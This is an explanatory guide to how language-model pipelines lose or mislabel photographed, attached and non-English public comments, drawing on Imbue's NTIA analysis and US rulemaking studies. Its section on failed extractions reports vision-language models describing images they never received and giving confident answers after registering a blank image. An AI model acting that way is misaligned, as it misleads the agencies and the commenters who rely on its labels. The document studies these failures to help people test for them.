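# How language models fail on images and non-English text sent by the public, and how to test for it

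## What outlier inputs are, and the comment analysis that exposed the problem

An outlier input is one that a system has no means of accepting, or of a kind that is rare or absent in the data used to train or test the system. Such inputs matter most for systems that receive whatever the public sends. Government agencies, online platforms and companies use language models to sort comments, moderate posts and answer questions. Most of what they receive is typed text in the country's main language. The rest includes photographed letters, charts, memes, comments in Spanish, and comments in languages such as Tigrinya (spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia), which people sometimes type in Latin letters instead of its own script. A system that handles the typed text well can fail on all of these with little effect on its overall accuracy, because they are few.

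A language model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and can classify text, summarize it or answer questions. A classifier is a system that assigns an input to one or more categories. It may be a small model trained for one task, or a large general-purpose language model that follows a written instruction, called a prompt. The classifier is one part of a pipeline, the full series of steps from receiving an input to producing an output, including file conversion and filters. Many errors on outlier inputs occur before the input reaches the model.

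### One comment, from submission to label

Public comments are what people and organizations submit when a government asks for views on a proposal. In the United States, most arrive through Regulations.gov. Agencies have looked for software to help with them for some time. The CDO Council, a body of federal chief data officers, piloted tools that group near-identical comments and sort the others by theme, so that reviewers can focus on the unique ones.

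In an invented example, an illustrator uses an agency's web form to say that two publishers have replaced her with image generators, that her income has halved, and that she wants the government to regulate the technology. She attaches a photograph of a letter from one of the publishers. A simple pipeline would treat her submission as follows.

1. An analyst downloads all the submissions. Hers is a record with a text field and one attached file.
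2. Software extracts the text of the attachments. A word-processor file gives up its text easily. A photograph gives up nothing unless the pipeline includes optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into machine-readable text.
3. Filters remove records that the later steps cannot use, for instance duplicates or very short texts.
4. A script places the remaining text in a prompt together with a question, such as whether the author is worried about losing income. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and generates an answer.
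5. The script stores the answer, "yes", as a label, and adds it to a count. The count becomes a percentage in somebody's report.

The illustrator's label is correct, although the pipeline dropped her photograph at step 2 without an error message. If she had put the whole complaint in the photographed letter and typed only "see attached", the record would have contained only twelve characters of text, and a length filter would have deleted it. If she had written in Spanish, a language filter might have deleted her comment, or the model might have given it a label that nobody on the team could check.

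Analysts also differ on what counts as one comment. PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses "comment" for a section of a letter or email that expresses a distinct idea, and calls the whole document "correspondence". By that definition, the illustrator has sent one piece of correspondence containing perhaps two comments, and each gets its own category. Other analysts label the submission as a whole. The choice affects error counts, because a lost photograph may mean one missing label or several.

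### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Engineers often call inputs like these "out-of-distribution", meaning that they come from a different population than some reference set. People use the phrase with three different reference sets in mind, and often do not say which one they mean.

- **Unlike the training data.** The model has seen little or nothing of the kind, so it has had little chance to learn it. Romanized Tigrinya is a likely example, because Tigrinya is a low-resource language (one with little digital text or labelled data) and the romanized form is rarer still.
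- **Unlike the test set.** The model may cope well or badly, but the people who evaluated the system did not include such inputs, so their accuracy figure carries no information about them.
- **In a format the pipeline cannot accept.** The input never reaches the model in a usable form. A text-only pipeline loses a photographed letter however capable the model is.

An input can be ordinary by one of these standards and an outlier by another. The table shows three cases for a text-only pipeline that its builders tested on typed English.

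| Input | Familiar from training? | Covered by the test? | Accepted by the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed comment in Spanish | Very probably | No | Yes, unless a language filter removes it |
| Typed comment in romanized Tigrinya | Barely | No | Yes, unless a language filter removes it |
| Photographed letter in English | The wording, yes | No | No, unless the pipeline includes OCR |

The Spanish comment causes the most confusion. Spanish is one of the most widely written languages on the internet, so a large general-purpose model will have been trained on a lot of it, and a vendor can truthfully say that the model knows Spanish. But only a test on Spanish comments can show whether this pipeline, with its English prompt and English category names, labels them as accurately as English ones. It would also be a mistake to treat the lack of a test as evidence that the model fails.

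*The need for trust*, by the AI company Imbue, makes the same point with a weather example. A model that passes a test using only data from Pittsburgh might do just as well on weather in sub-Saharan Africa, but the test doesn't guarantee that.

The fix also depends on which meaning applies. If the model has never learned the language, the operator needs a different model, a translation step or a human reader. If the test set left the language out, the first step is to collect and label examples, which may show that nothing else needs fixing. A format problem requires a change to the pipeline, and rewriting the prompt won't solve it.

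### Imbue's analysis of the NTIA comments

Imbue's warning about testing came from its analysis of real public comments. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public what self-regulatory, regulatory and other measures could hold those who build and use AI systems accountable. According to NTIA's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the request contained 34 questions and drew over 1,440 unique comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing for themselves. An NTIA employee read every comment, so Imbue's analysis, done outside the agency, did not keep any from being considered. Imbue had also submitted a comment of its own.

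Imbue wanted to know what worried the individual commenters, and whether an analyst could trust a publicly available language model to analyze such a body of text. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* records several failed attempts before the final design. Summaries written by the model often hid important content and misstated the commenter's concerns. Answers on a five-point scale were unreliable, partly because it was unclear what "some concern" should mean. Open questions, such as what the commenter does for a living, produced answers that were hard to process.

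The team settled on 15 questions that a reader could answer with yes, no or unsure. Two asked whether the author was an artist or writer, or a software developer. Two asked about harm, either to the author personally or to a specific group. Nine asked whether the author expressed a particular concern:

- economic impacts such as job loss
- AI systems behaving out of control
- bias and discrimination
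- loss of privacy
- cyberterrorism and national security
- copyright
- misinformation
- deepfakes and impersonation
- manipulation by AI, or AI lacking human values

The last two asked whether the author called for regulation and whether the author thought that regulating AI properly would be difficult.

Imbue asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, each question about each submission at least three times and kept the most common answer, because a language model's output varies by chance. The team set the "temperature", which controls how much the output varies, to a low 0.2. GPT-4 did better than Anthropic's Claude-2 on this task. Somewhat unexpectedly, a plain request for an answer matched or beat prompts that told the model to reason first. When told to reason first, the model tended to cite evidence that was not in the submission and so reported concerns that its author had never raised.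 When the model also had to criticize its own reasoning, it answered "unsure" much more often.

#### What the filters removed

Before the final run, Imbue removed five groups of submissions, and the counts below are Imbue's. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue's companion analysis of the whole docket, counts 1,262 individual commenters. This report uses that figure as the total because it equals the number of submissions kept plus the number removed.

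| Group | Submissions | Share of 1,262 |
|---|---|---|
| Not in English | 3 | 0.24% |
| Only image attachments | 2 | 0.16% |
| Duplicates | 14 | 1.11% |
| Too short (75-character threshold) | 30 | 2.38% |
| Too long (20,000-character threshold) | 15 | 1.19% |
| All removed | 64 | 5.07% |
| Kept | 1,198 | 94.93% |

Only five of the 1,262 submissions, or about 0.4%, were non-English or image-only. Even if GPT-4 had labelled all five wrongly, they could not have shifted any percentage in Imbue's results by more than 0.4 of a point. Imbue reported, for example, that three quarters of the individual commenters called for regulation of AI, and five submissions would not change that finding. Members of the team also read the removed submissions and concluded that leaving them out did not substantially affect the findings.

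Yet in its list of limitations, Imbue calls the filters a "particularly pernicious form of bias" and advises future projects with higher stakes to take them into account. Both judgements can be right, because excluding so few comments has little effect on the overall percentage but still leaves those commenters out. Errors that fall at random across commenters tend to cancel out, but a language filter consistently removes people who don't write in English. If their concerns differ from those of English speakers, collecting more comments won't correct the omission. Imbue could read its 64 exclusions by hand, but at the same 5% rate, the docket of 100,000 comments it imagines elsewhere in its post would produce about 5,000.

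The 0.4% also probably understates how much unusual material the docket held, because it covers only submissions that were entirely images or not in English. When a submission had an attachment, Imbue added the attachment's text to the typed comment, but it does not say what happened to charts, photographs or screenshots alongside that text. If the extraction step took only the text, as the description suggests, those pictures were left out of submissions that Imbue counted as fully analysed, and nobody has published a count of them.

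The figure also doesn't carry over to other consultations. NTIA asked the public a set of questions about AI policy, in English. *NTIA Request for Comment*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), reproduces filing instructions that call for typed, double-spaced, signed and dated submissions. People who follow such instructions send few photographed letters. An agency that asks tenants about housing conditions, for example, could reasonably expect more photographs and more languages.

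#### How Imbue checked the answers

Imbue scored GPT-4 against two sets of human answers. The smaller was a gold set of 18 submissions with carefully checked human answers. The team chose submissions of varied length, and made sure that each question had at least one "yes" and one "no" among the model's preliminary answers. Imbue says in one place that it hand-selected the 18 and in another that it drew them pseudorandomly under these constraints. Team members and ten outside participants answered all 15 questions for each submission. Where participants disagreed or mostly chose "unsure", the team rewrote or dropped the question, then tried again. For example, it narrowed a question about "loss of privacy or misuse of personal or restricted data" to loss of privacy alone.

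The larger set came from Prolific, a service that recruits paid participants for online studies. Imbue recruited 406 people, each of whom read six submissions per survey, one from the gold set and five others. Three people rated each batch. The team discarded the work of anyone whose answers differed too much from the gold answers or the other raters' answers, and recruited replacements. The participants rated 929 submissions in total.

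GPT-4 came slightly closer to the gold answers than the participants did. With only 18 submissions, this is a rough estimate, and Imbue cautions that the difference may not be statistically significant. Both GPT-4 and the participants more often reported a concern that was absent than missed one that was present. Missed concerns had been more common with earlier prompts and with another model. Participants agreed most on whether the author was an artist or a developer, and least on whether the author feared that AI would lack human values or behave out of control.

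The validation is careful for typed English comments, more so than many commercial claims about similar tools, but it could not have revealed much about outlier inputs because the design excluded them at several points. Participants had to live in the United States, hold US nationality and be proficient in English. They saw no submission longer than 2,000 characters, which partly explains why about 270 of the 1,198 analysed submissions have no rating from them. The language filter had removed the non-English submissions before the final run. Even if GPT-4 had read those three submissions perfectly, Imbue's human checks included no raters chosen to confirm it.

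Cost was part of the reason Imbue did not use bilingual raters, who would have been an added expense for only three submissions. Imbue had spent around $4,000 on human labelling and a similar amount on language model fees, including about $1,000 for the final run, which took eight hours.

#### The reported trouble with graphics and other languages

Imbue's team noticed that the model had trouble with outlier inputs, such as comments that used graphics or were not in English, and remarked that this matters particularly for applications open to the public. Its account covers the finding in one sentence, with no error rate for either kind of input, no examples, and no description of what went wrong.

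The sentence is evidence that a competent team ran into a problem on real public comments, but it is poor evidence about the cause. For graphics, the most likely cause is the pipeline's format, since everything Imbue describes sending to GPT-4 was text. For other languages, GPT-4 may have misread the comments, the English prompt may have worked badly with them, or the obstacle may have been the human raters. Imbue attributes its exclusions to limits of an approach "based on LLMs and human labeling" and does not separate the two. It also does not name the languages, so the case does not show that GPT-4 could not read Spanish or any other particular language.

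Imbue lists as a limitation that a model might do badly on a certain type of question only when the submission has a certain format, and that aggregate figures would hide this. The team did not think this had happened to any significant degree in its own data. The way to check is to compute accuracy separately for each kind of input, called subgroup accuracy, but Imbue did not publish these figures for attachments, scans or languages.

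### When the analysis took place, and what GPT-4 could then accept

The best estimate for the original analysis is the second half of 2023, an early period for these tools, though the exact date is uncertain. The two posts on the individual comments show only that Imbue last updated them on 15 and 16 June 2026, and the dated list of posts on Imbue's blog omits them, but the analysis was certainly not done in 2026. The deadline for comments was 12 June 2023, and four days later NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447. The experiments included a comparison with Claude-2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, so they date from that summer at the earliest.

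The date matters because it determines whether Imbue could have sent GPT-4 images. OpenAI listed image input as a new feature of its API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests to its models, when it introduced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 (TechForge, 2024). Before then, developers could send GPT-4 only text through the API, so Imbue could not have shown it a photograph. If Imbue ran its analysis later, it would have had to select a separate preview model for images, and it mentions only GPT-4. In either case, the two image-only submissions were outliers because of their format, and their exclusion is not evidence of how well a model reads pictures.

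Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have since become common. OpenAI made image input generally available in its API in April 2024, TechForge reported. A team repeating the analysis today could send the photographed letter straight to the model, but would then have to check how accurately the model read it.

### Imbue's two recommendations

Imbue drew two recommendations from the exercise, both of which apply regardless of the model used. The first is for developers and policymakers to recognize that evaluations of language models do not necessarily generalize. A good score on one dataset suggests that a similar score is possible elsewhere, but the operator still has to test the system on the uses it will serve. Imbue asks for a test set that fits the application and covers most reasonable uses of it, though it concedes that complete coverage may be impossible in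 a large domain. For a system open to the public, reasonable uses include a comment in Spanish and a scanned letter. Imbue's own test set met that standard for the 1,198 submissions it kept, but would not have met it for a live public service.

The second recommendation is that policymakers should demand enough transparency about evaluations for critical applications, such as those in government. Disclosures must cover what the test data contain and how the evaluators measured success. Imbue cautions that transparency is not enough by itself, since its value depends on what developers must disclose and whether anyone enforces the rule. It also warns that publishing a test set lets a developer train on it and inflate the score.

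Imbue largely followed its own advice. It published its code, its questions and the number of submissions each filter removed, which people outside the company need to calculate the 0.4%. If an agency reported only GPT-4's agreement with the gold set, its readers would not learn that any commenter had written in another language or sent a picture.

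## Finding out what the public sends and what must be read

Imbue counted the submissions that its filters removed. Anyone running a similar system needs an inventory of inputs earlier, before choosing a model. This is a table of everything people have sent, sorted by format, language and length, that also records how much of it the pipeline can read. The team can use it to decide where to spend money. If most of the substantive content arrives in PDF files, extracting their text matters more than the choice of model. If 200 people have written in Vietnamese, the team needs somebody who reads Vietnamese.

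Most of the evidence here comes from US rulemaking, because researchers can download the comments that agencies post. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments.

### How comments reach a US agency

Over 180 agencies post their proposals on Regulations.gov, as Schroeder reported in *Bulk Data Download is here on Regulations.Gov!* (2022). Commenters can type in a text box and attach files. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, lists 21 accepted file extensions and a limit of 10 MB per file. The extensions cover PDF, Word, spreadsheet and slide files, and seven are for images, so a commenter can attach a photographed letter as a JPEG.

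The text box holds 5,000 characters, and commenters have to type something in it even when their comment is in an attached file. ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, says that people with longer comments type "See Attached". No Kid Hungry (2023), a campaign against child hunger, suggests in its guide that supporters type "Please see the attachment". The illustrator who typed only "see attached" was therefore using the form as intended.

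The limit is tighter for some languages. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages Regulations.gov, applies it to bytes as well as characters when comments arrive through its API. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, each Tigrinya letter takes three bytes, so a comment in Tigrinya would hit the limit after about 1,660 letters. Arabic and Cyrillic letters take two bytes each. People who write in these scripts have more reason to put their comment in an attachment, where a text-only pipeline will miss it. The API also rejects emoji.

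Comments also arrive by email and on paper. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scans bundles of handwritten campaign letters and posts them as PDF files. It tells commenters that any audio or video must come with a written comment, which it treats as the official comment, and that it generally does not consider material they only link to. An inventory of EPA comments should therefore record links and recordings separately.

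Some agencies do not use Regulations.gov for comments, and Spangher and colleagues had to collect from 16 systems. Two agencies with their own systems, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, accept short comments from individuals through one route and longer or organizational filings through another, according to the CDO Council's *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (2021). An export from one route would give a misleading picture of the other.

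Even the number of comments received takes some care to establish.

- One record can hold several comments. GSA gives the example of a single PDF that carries five submissions.
- An agency has to approve a comment sent through the API before it appears on the site, so a download during the comment period may be incomplete.
- The site's own counter can mislead. A blog post, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, complains that readers wrongly take the published figure for the number of comments submitted.
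- For most mass mailings, EPA posts one sample letter along with a total count.

Mass-mailing campaigns can account for almost all the comments an agency receives. EPA's proposed drinking-water limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, drew about 122,200 comments in 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments*, a paper by the consultancy Cadmus, about 120,500 of these were mass mailings, which left roughly 1,700 unique submissions. An operator should record both the total and the number of unique submissions, because almost any problem among the 1,700 would look negligible as a percentage of 122,200.

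### Where content disappears before a model sees it

The first place to look is the file that the comment system exports. In 2023 an interagency team had to review 20,255 comments on how the government measures race and ethnicity. Kopp, a data scientist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, writes in *Clustering Federal Register Comments for Efficient, Manual Review* that the administrative panel of Regulations.gov gave reviewers a spreadsheet with links to the comments instead of their text. He built a pipeline that fetched the typed text automatically, but it did not handle PDF or Word attachments, which he left for a future version. Two years earlier, the CDO Council's pilot had also left attachment analysis for future work.

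The public download has a similar weakness. Regulations.gov emails the user a link to a CSV file, a plain-text table that can hold the web address of a photograph but not the photograph itself.

Sources disagree about whether the API supplies attachments. Huang, who compiled a public dataset of comments, says that the API has no access to them and that the dataset stores attachment-only comments as null. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) also report in *When Models Disagree* that the API provides no attachment links, and say they obtained the files by working out the pattern of their web addresses. According to GSA's documentation, however, the API leaves attachments out by default but can include them on request. The quickest way to check a particular docket (the agency's folder for one proposal) is to request a comment known to have a file and see what comes back.

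When software fails to extract text from a file, it may return garbage instead of an empty field. Najera and colleagues studied 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about which foods certain shops must stock. Their software returned about 15 characters of garbage for each of 13 scanned attachments, so a check for blank text would have missed these failures.

A model may also classify a comment whose substance is missing. In one comment from the same docket, the agency had replaced the substance with a notice that it had redacted confidential business information. The four language models in the study still classified the comment, and disagreed about its stance. The researchers noticed only when it appeared in a sample for human labelling, and they swapped it for another. In a pipeline without human labelling, the model's label would have gone into the totals.

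*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments bring evidence to regulators, dropped every comment shorter than two pages, on the grounds that short comments are unlikely to be substantive. This length filter removed 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them (79.67%) written by individuals. The researchers also dropped every attachment after the first, having looked through all 165 submissions with several attachments and found that the later files were mostly duplicates or supporting material, including research papers, news articles and images. These choices are defensible for a study of evidence, but an agency that copied the two-page rule would discard most of what ordinary people send.

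Truncation has a milder effect and is harder to notice, because the record stays in the dataset. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a language model to match EPA comments to the legal obligations they discussed. Their first version cut comments off at 1,400 characters, which shortened the text in 18.77% of the pairs they examined. When they raised the limit to 5,000 characters, only 1% of pairs lost text, and the ratio of opposition to support moved by 3.8%. They needed this comparison to know that their main conclusions held.

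None of the fields that GSA lists for a comment records its language, so language filters depend on software that guesses it. If a comment says only "see attached" and the attachment is a letter in Spanish, the software can't guess the letter's language from those two words, and the comment will count as English.

These losses affect different groups. Companies and other organizations often put their arguments in a PDF, so a pipeline that reads only the text box under-represents them, as both Fan and Yao and Huang warn. A minimum length mainly removes submissions from individuals. Applying both does not restore the balance, because the pipeline then misses long submissions from organizations and short ones from individuals.

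### What researchers have counted

The published figures vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Yao | 786,197 EPA comments, 2010–2022 | 446,653 (56.8%) had their content only in an attachment |
| Spangher and colleagues | 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies | About 29% not usable after processing |
| *The New Era of Tech-Enabled Traceability* (2026) | 361 PDF files sent to the Food and Drug Administration about a food-tracing rule | 93 (25.8%) broken, duplicate or impossible to convert to text |
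| Najera and colleagues | 1,260 comments to the Department of Agriculture | 22 (1.7%) unusable: 13 scans, 8 withheld attachments, 1 redaction |
| Imbue | 1,262 comments to NTIA from individuals | 5 (0.4%) non-English or image-only |

The EPA figure is the most useful for planning. It means a pipeline that read only the text box would have missed the substance of more than half the comments. Most of that content is recoverable, though. Fan and Yao extracted text from 1,634 of 1,769 sampled attachments (92.4%), using ordinary text extraction, then OCR, then a vision-language model for what was left. If the same rate held for all 446,653, about 34,000 comments would still be unread. That is a rough guess, because the sample came from 36 rulemakings chosen partly for the attention they attracted. Attachments from organizations and from older dockets made up a disproportionate share of the failures.

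Comments on popular proposals seem to be harder to process. In those 36 rulemakings, 32.1% of comments could be analysed before any attachments were recovered, compared with 47.7% in the rest of the EPA data. Fan and Yao attribute the gap to attachment-only comments and form letters.

An average across agencies is a poor guide to any one of them. The FCC alone accounts for 30.6 million of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected. They could use more than 95% of the comments from NTIA but only 43% of those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though both are part of the Department of Commerce. Imbue happened to work with comments from one of the easier agencies. Spangher and colleagues attribute the losses to records they could not reach and PDFs they could not parse, but they don't say how much each contributed.

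Handwriting and language are much less well documented than attachments. EPA explains how it posts handwritten letters but gives no count of them, and Fan and Yao's 56.8% includes both scans and Word files. The table's only figure for languages is Imbue's, which does not apply to other consultations, so operators will have to count in their own submissions.

### What the operator must do with these inputs

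US law requires agencies to consider what a public comment contains, whatever its format. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a binding rule must accept written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record. They also read the act as requiring a response to significant comments, although Spangher and colleagues note that the agency may agree, disagree or simply address the point. The CDO Council describes significant comments as those that would require a change to the proposed rule, and says that judging relevance and significance requires human review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that agencies must consider the substance of a comment and not the identity of its author.

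Nobody can judge the relevance of a scanned letter without reading it, so an agency can't show that it was free to ignore comments just because a format or length filter removed them. The duty to consider relevant comments doesn't require a language model to do the reading, and one employee could read 13 scanned letters in a day. This duty applies only to rulemaking, so it did not cover NTIA's request for comment on AI accountability, which proposed no rule.

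Under its published AI policy, EPA may use AI to pick out substantive comments, separate their arguments, sort them by topic and write summaries. Humans supervise the process and draft the responses, which are still based on the comments themselves. These are EPA's commitments, and other agencies may work differently.

On 1 March 2025, Executive Order 14224 made English the official language of the United States and revoked Executive Order 13166, which had required agencies since 2000 to plan for people with limited English. The 2025 order lets each agency head decide whether to keep offering documents and services in other languages. EPA's page on commenting, updated in October 2025, still had links for readers of Spanish, Arabic, Vietnamese and several other languages. Neither the order nor the Administrative Procedure Act expressly allows an agency to disregard a comment because it is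 in Spanish, or expressly requires the agency to translate it. An operator should get legal advice on the current guidance, and meanwhile keep non-English comments in the record and have somebody read them.

In the United Kingdom, the central duty comes from case law. A public body that consults must consult properly, even if no statute required it to consult. The requirements are known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case against Brent council, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014 in a case against Haringey council. One of them is that the decision-maker must conscientiously take the responses into account. A body that deleted every photographed response unread would struggle to show that it had done so, although the principles do not mention software.

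Under the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011, the Welsh Language Commissioner gives each covered body a notice listing the standards it must meet. The standards for councils and the Welsh Government include replying in Welsh to Welsh correspondence that needs a reply, and asking in consultations about effects on the Welsh language. Standards differ between bodies, so the notice is the document to check. For a body under these standards, an English-only filter creates a legal risk and leaves a gap in the data.

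It is also good practice, though beyond the duties described here, to tell a commenter that a file would not open, pay for translation into English, and publish the number of exclusions with the results. US agencies face official pressure to do the last of these, because a GAO report questioned whether they fully describe their comment data and its limitations to the public.

### Building the inventory

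The work takes a few days for a docket of several thousand comments, most of it spent opening files.

1. Download every record with its attachments, keep the original files, and compare the total with the agency's own count of what it received.
2. Flag each record that has an attachment and little or no typed text.
3. Extract the text and compare its length with the number of pages. A three-page PDF that yields 15 characters is probably a scan.
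4. Run language-identification software on the extracted text as well as on the text box, and have a person look at whatever the software cannot place.
5. Open a random sample of originals to find what the software missed, such as a chart inside a Word file or a handwritten note in the margin. If 300 records contain no example of something, it could still make up about 1% of the docket.
6. Name a person to review each group that the model will not label.

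The table shows the result for an invented consultation on housing conditions with 4,000 submissions, not including duplicate campaign letters, which the agency counts separately. "Readable" means that the pipeline extracted everything in the submission, including any pictures. "Excluded" means that the model will not label it. A submission can be both, because the team may have no reason to trust the model with a comment even when the pipeline extracted all of it, so the two columns need not add up to the number received. The model labels 3,715 submissions, or 92.9%, and people read the other 285.

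| Format | Language | Length | Received | Readable | Excluded | Who reviews the exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in the text box | English | 75–5,000 characters | 2,545 | 2,545 | 0 | None to review |
| Typed in the text box | Spanish | 75–5,000 characters | 140 | 140 | 0 | None to review |
| Typed in the text box | Romanized Tigrinya | 75–1,500 characters | 12 | 12 | 12 | Contracted translator |
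| Typed in the text box, no attachment | Mostly English | Under 75 characters | 48 | 48 | 48 | Analyst reads all of them |
| "See attached" with a Word file or text PDF | English | 1–60 pages | 900 | 880 | 20 | Docket clerk, who asks for a new copy |
| Scanned or photographed printed letter | English | 1–3 pages | 210 | 150 | 60 | Analyst reads the originals |
| Handwritten letter | English and Spanish | 1–2 pages | 85 | 0 | 85 | Bilingual caseworker |
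| Typed text with a chart or photograph | English | Up to 5,000 characters plus images | 60 | 0 | 60 | Housing specialist views text and images together |
| **Total** | | | **4,000** | **3,775** | **285** | |

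## Extracting the content of images and attachments

In the invented housing consultation, 355 of the 4,000 submissions were scanned or photographed letters, handwritten letters, or typed comments with a chart or photograph. The pipeline can ignore these images, extract their text with OCR, or give them to a vision-language model. Each option loses different information, and some losses are much easier to notice than others.

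### What each option keeps and loses

A pipeline that ignores images keeps only the typed text. This does no harm when the image is a company logo, but it loses the whole comment when the typed text is "see attached". The loss isn't visible in the output, but it can be found using the inventory's flag for comments that have attachments and little typed text.

OCR works in steps, and each step can lose something.

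1. The software straightens the image and sharpens the contrast between ink and paper. Faint pencil may vanish here.
2. It finds the lines of text and puts them in order. On a page with two columns, it may join half of one sentence to half of another.
3. It recognizes the characters in each line. A crease or shadow can change a word or remove it.
4. A script puts the result in the prompt, and the language model labels it as if somebody had typed it.

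OCR extracts only the text in an image. It returns nothing from a photograph of mould on a bedroom wall, because there is no text to read. From a bar chart, it extracts the axis labels and perhaps a few numbers, but not the heights of the bars. It usually misses crossings-out and ticks in boxes, and it reads a meme's words without the picture that gives them their meaning. Severe errors produce nonsense, but mild ones leave ordinary-looking text with a word wrong or missing. The main advantage of OCR is that it produces a transcript that a person can compare with the original.

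A vision-language model receives the image with the prompt and returns a label. It can use the mould, the bars and the layout. However, it produces no transcript unless the prompt asks for one, so when it misreads a letter, the operator sees only a wrong label, perhaps with a plausible explanation.

The last two options now overlap, because many recent OCR programs are small vision-language models trained to transcribe pages. They read better than older programs, but their mistakes tend to be fluent and therefore harder to spot.

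### Why a failed extraction still gets a label

When a file is missing, ordinary software often stops with an error message, but a prompted classifier keeps running. If the prompt asks whether the commenter reports damp and allows the answers yes, no and unsure, the model will usually pick one of the three even if the space for the comment is empty or holds a few characters of garbage from a failed scan. The script checks that the answer is on the list, so it accepts "no" without raising an error.

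These errors don't cancel out. Suppose OCR fails on 60 of the scanned letters, and 30 of their senders reported damp. If the model answers "no" for all 60, the agency's count is 30 too low, and the missing 30 are all people who sent letters.

A vision-language model can fail in the same way when the image is missing or blank. In a small demonstration, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, but sent no image. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and a Mistral model chose a building. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to label whether a sentence matched a picture. Given an all-black picture, it described a person washing dishes at a sink and used this as evidence for its label.

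Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models describe images they were never given. They wrote questions about images in 20 categories, left the images out, and counted the answers that described visual details without any sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. A failed upload can therefore go unnoticed, because the model may describe the missing image anyway.

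Models differ widely in how often they answer questions about a blank image. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with blank images. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Mistral's Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Across all nine models, the researchers' measurements indicated that in 28.1% of cases the model had registered that the image was blank but made up an answer anyway. Human readers found no sign of the blank image in 80% of those answers. A model's confidence is not a dependable warning either. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed written descriptions and found that accuracy fell and the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether it was right. The study used LLaVA, an older open model, so newer ones may behave better.

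To test whether a model uses the images it receives, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing its answers with and without them. An operator can do this in an afternoon. If the labels for 100 photographed letters hardly change when the photographs are removed, the model wasn't using them.

### How a vision-language model processes a page

Most open vision-language models have two main parts, an encoder for images and a language model. A photographed letter goes through them as follows.

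1. Software resizes the photograph to dimensions that the model accepts, or cuts it into several tiles.
2. It divides the result into a grid of small squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide.
3. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. At first the numbers describe only what is inside the square. The encoder then combines them with information from other patches, so that the numbers for half a letter "n" also reflect the other half.
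4. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. They are now called visual tokens. Many models merge neighbouring patches around this stage to save computation.
5. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the prompt, and generates its answer.

A single word takes up very little of a page image. A US letter page resized to 850 by 1,100 pixels has 100 pixels per inch. Divided into 14-pixel patches, it becomes a grid of about 61 by 79, or roughly 4,800 patches. At this size, ten-point type is about 14 pixels tall and the word "not" is about 18 pixels wide, so the word covers only a few patches. At half the resolution, the "n" and the "o" are each about three pixels tall.

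*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shrank pictures of text and found that most models kept their accuracy down to half the original resolution, then lost it quickly. In *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the example model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, scored 3.1 points lower on pictures of text than on the text itself, but 7.7 points lower when the type was 9-point and 9.2 points lower when it imitated handwriting. *Reading, Not Thinking* also found handwriting the most damaging style, and changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 47 points. These were computer fonts, in which every "a" is identical, so they vary less than real handwriting.

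Layout causes a separate problem, because the model has to work out which line follows which. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that error rates in several models of that time rose sharply with layout complexity and the number of lines, though the best models were less affected. In a chart, much of the information is in positions and lengths instead of words. To read a bar, the model has to relate the bar's top edge to a scale that may be dozens of patches away.

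### The same words as text and as a picture

To measure how much accuracy a model loses when it reads text from an image, researchers give it the same questions twice, once as text and once as an image of the text. Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and six open models this way. Their tests included MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and questions about scientific papers and Wikipedia pages, for which they used images of the real pages. Liu and colleagues tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, about two thirds of which also included a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

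| Experiment | Model | Questions | As text | As a picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 92.33 | 90.93 | −1.40 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | 95.83 | 96.51 | +0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 93.56 | 30.71 | −62.85 |
| Sun and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B | GSM8K | 95.30 | 95.30 | 0.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Scientific papers | 51.92 | 77.25 | +25.33 |
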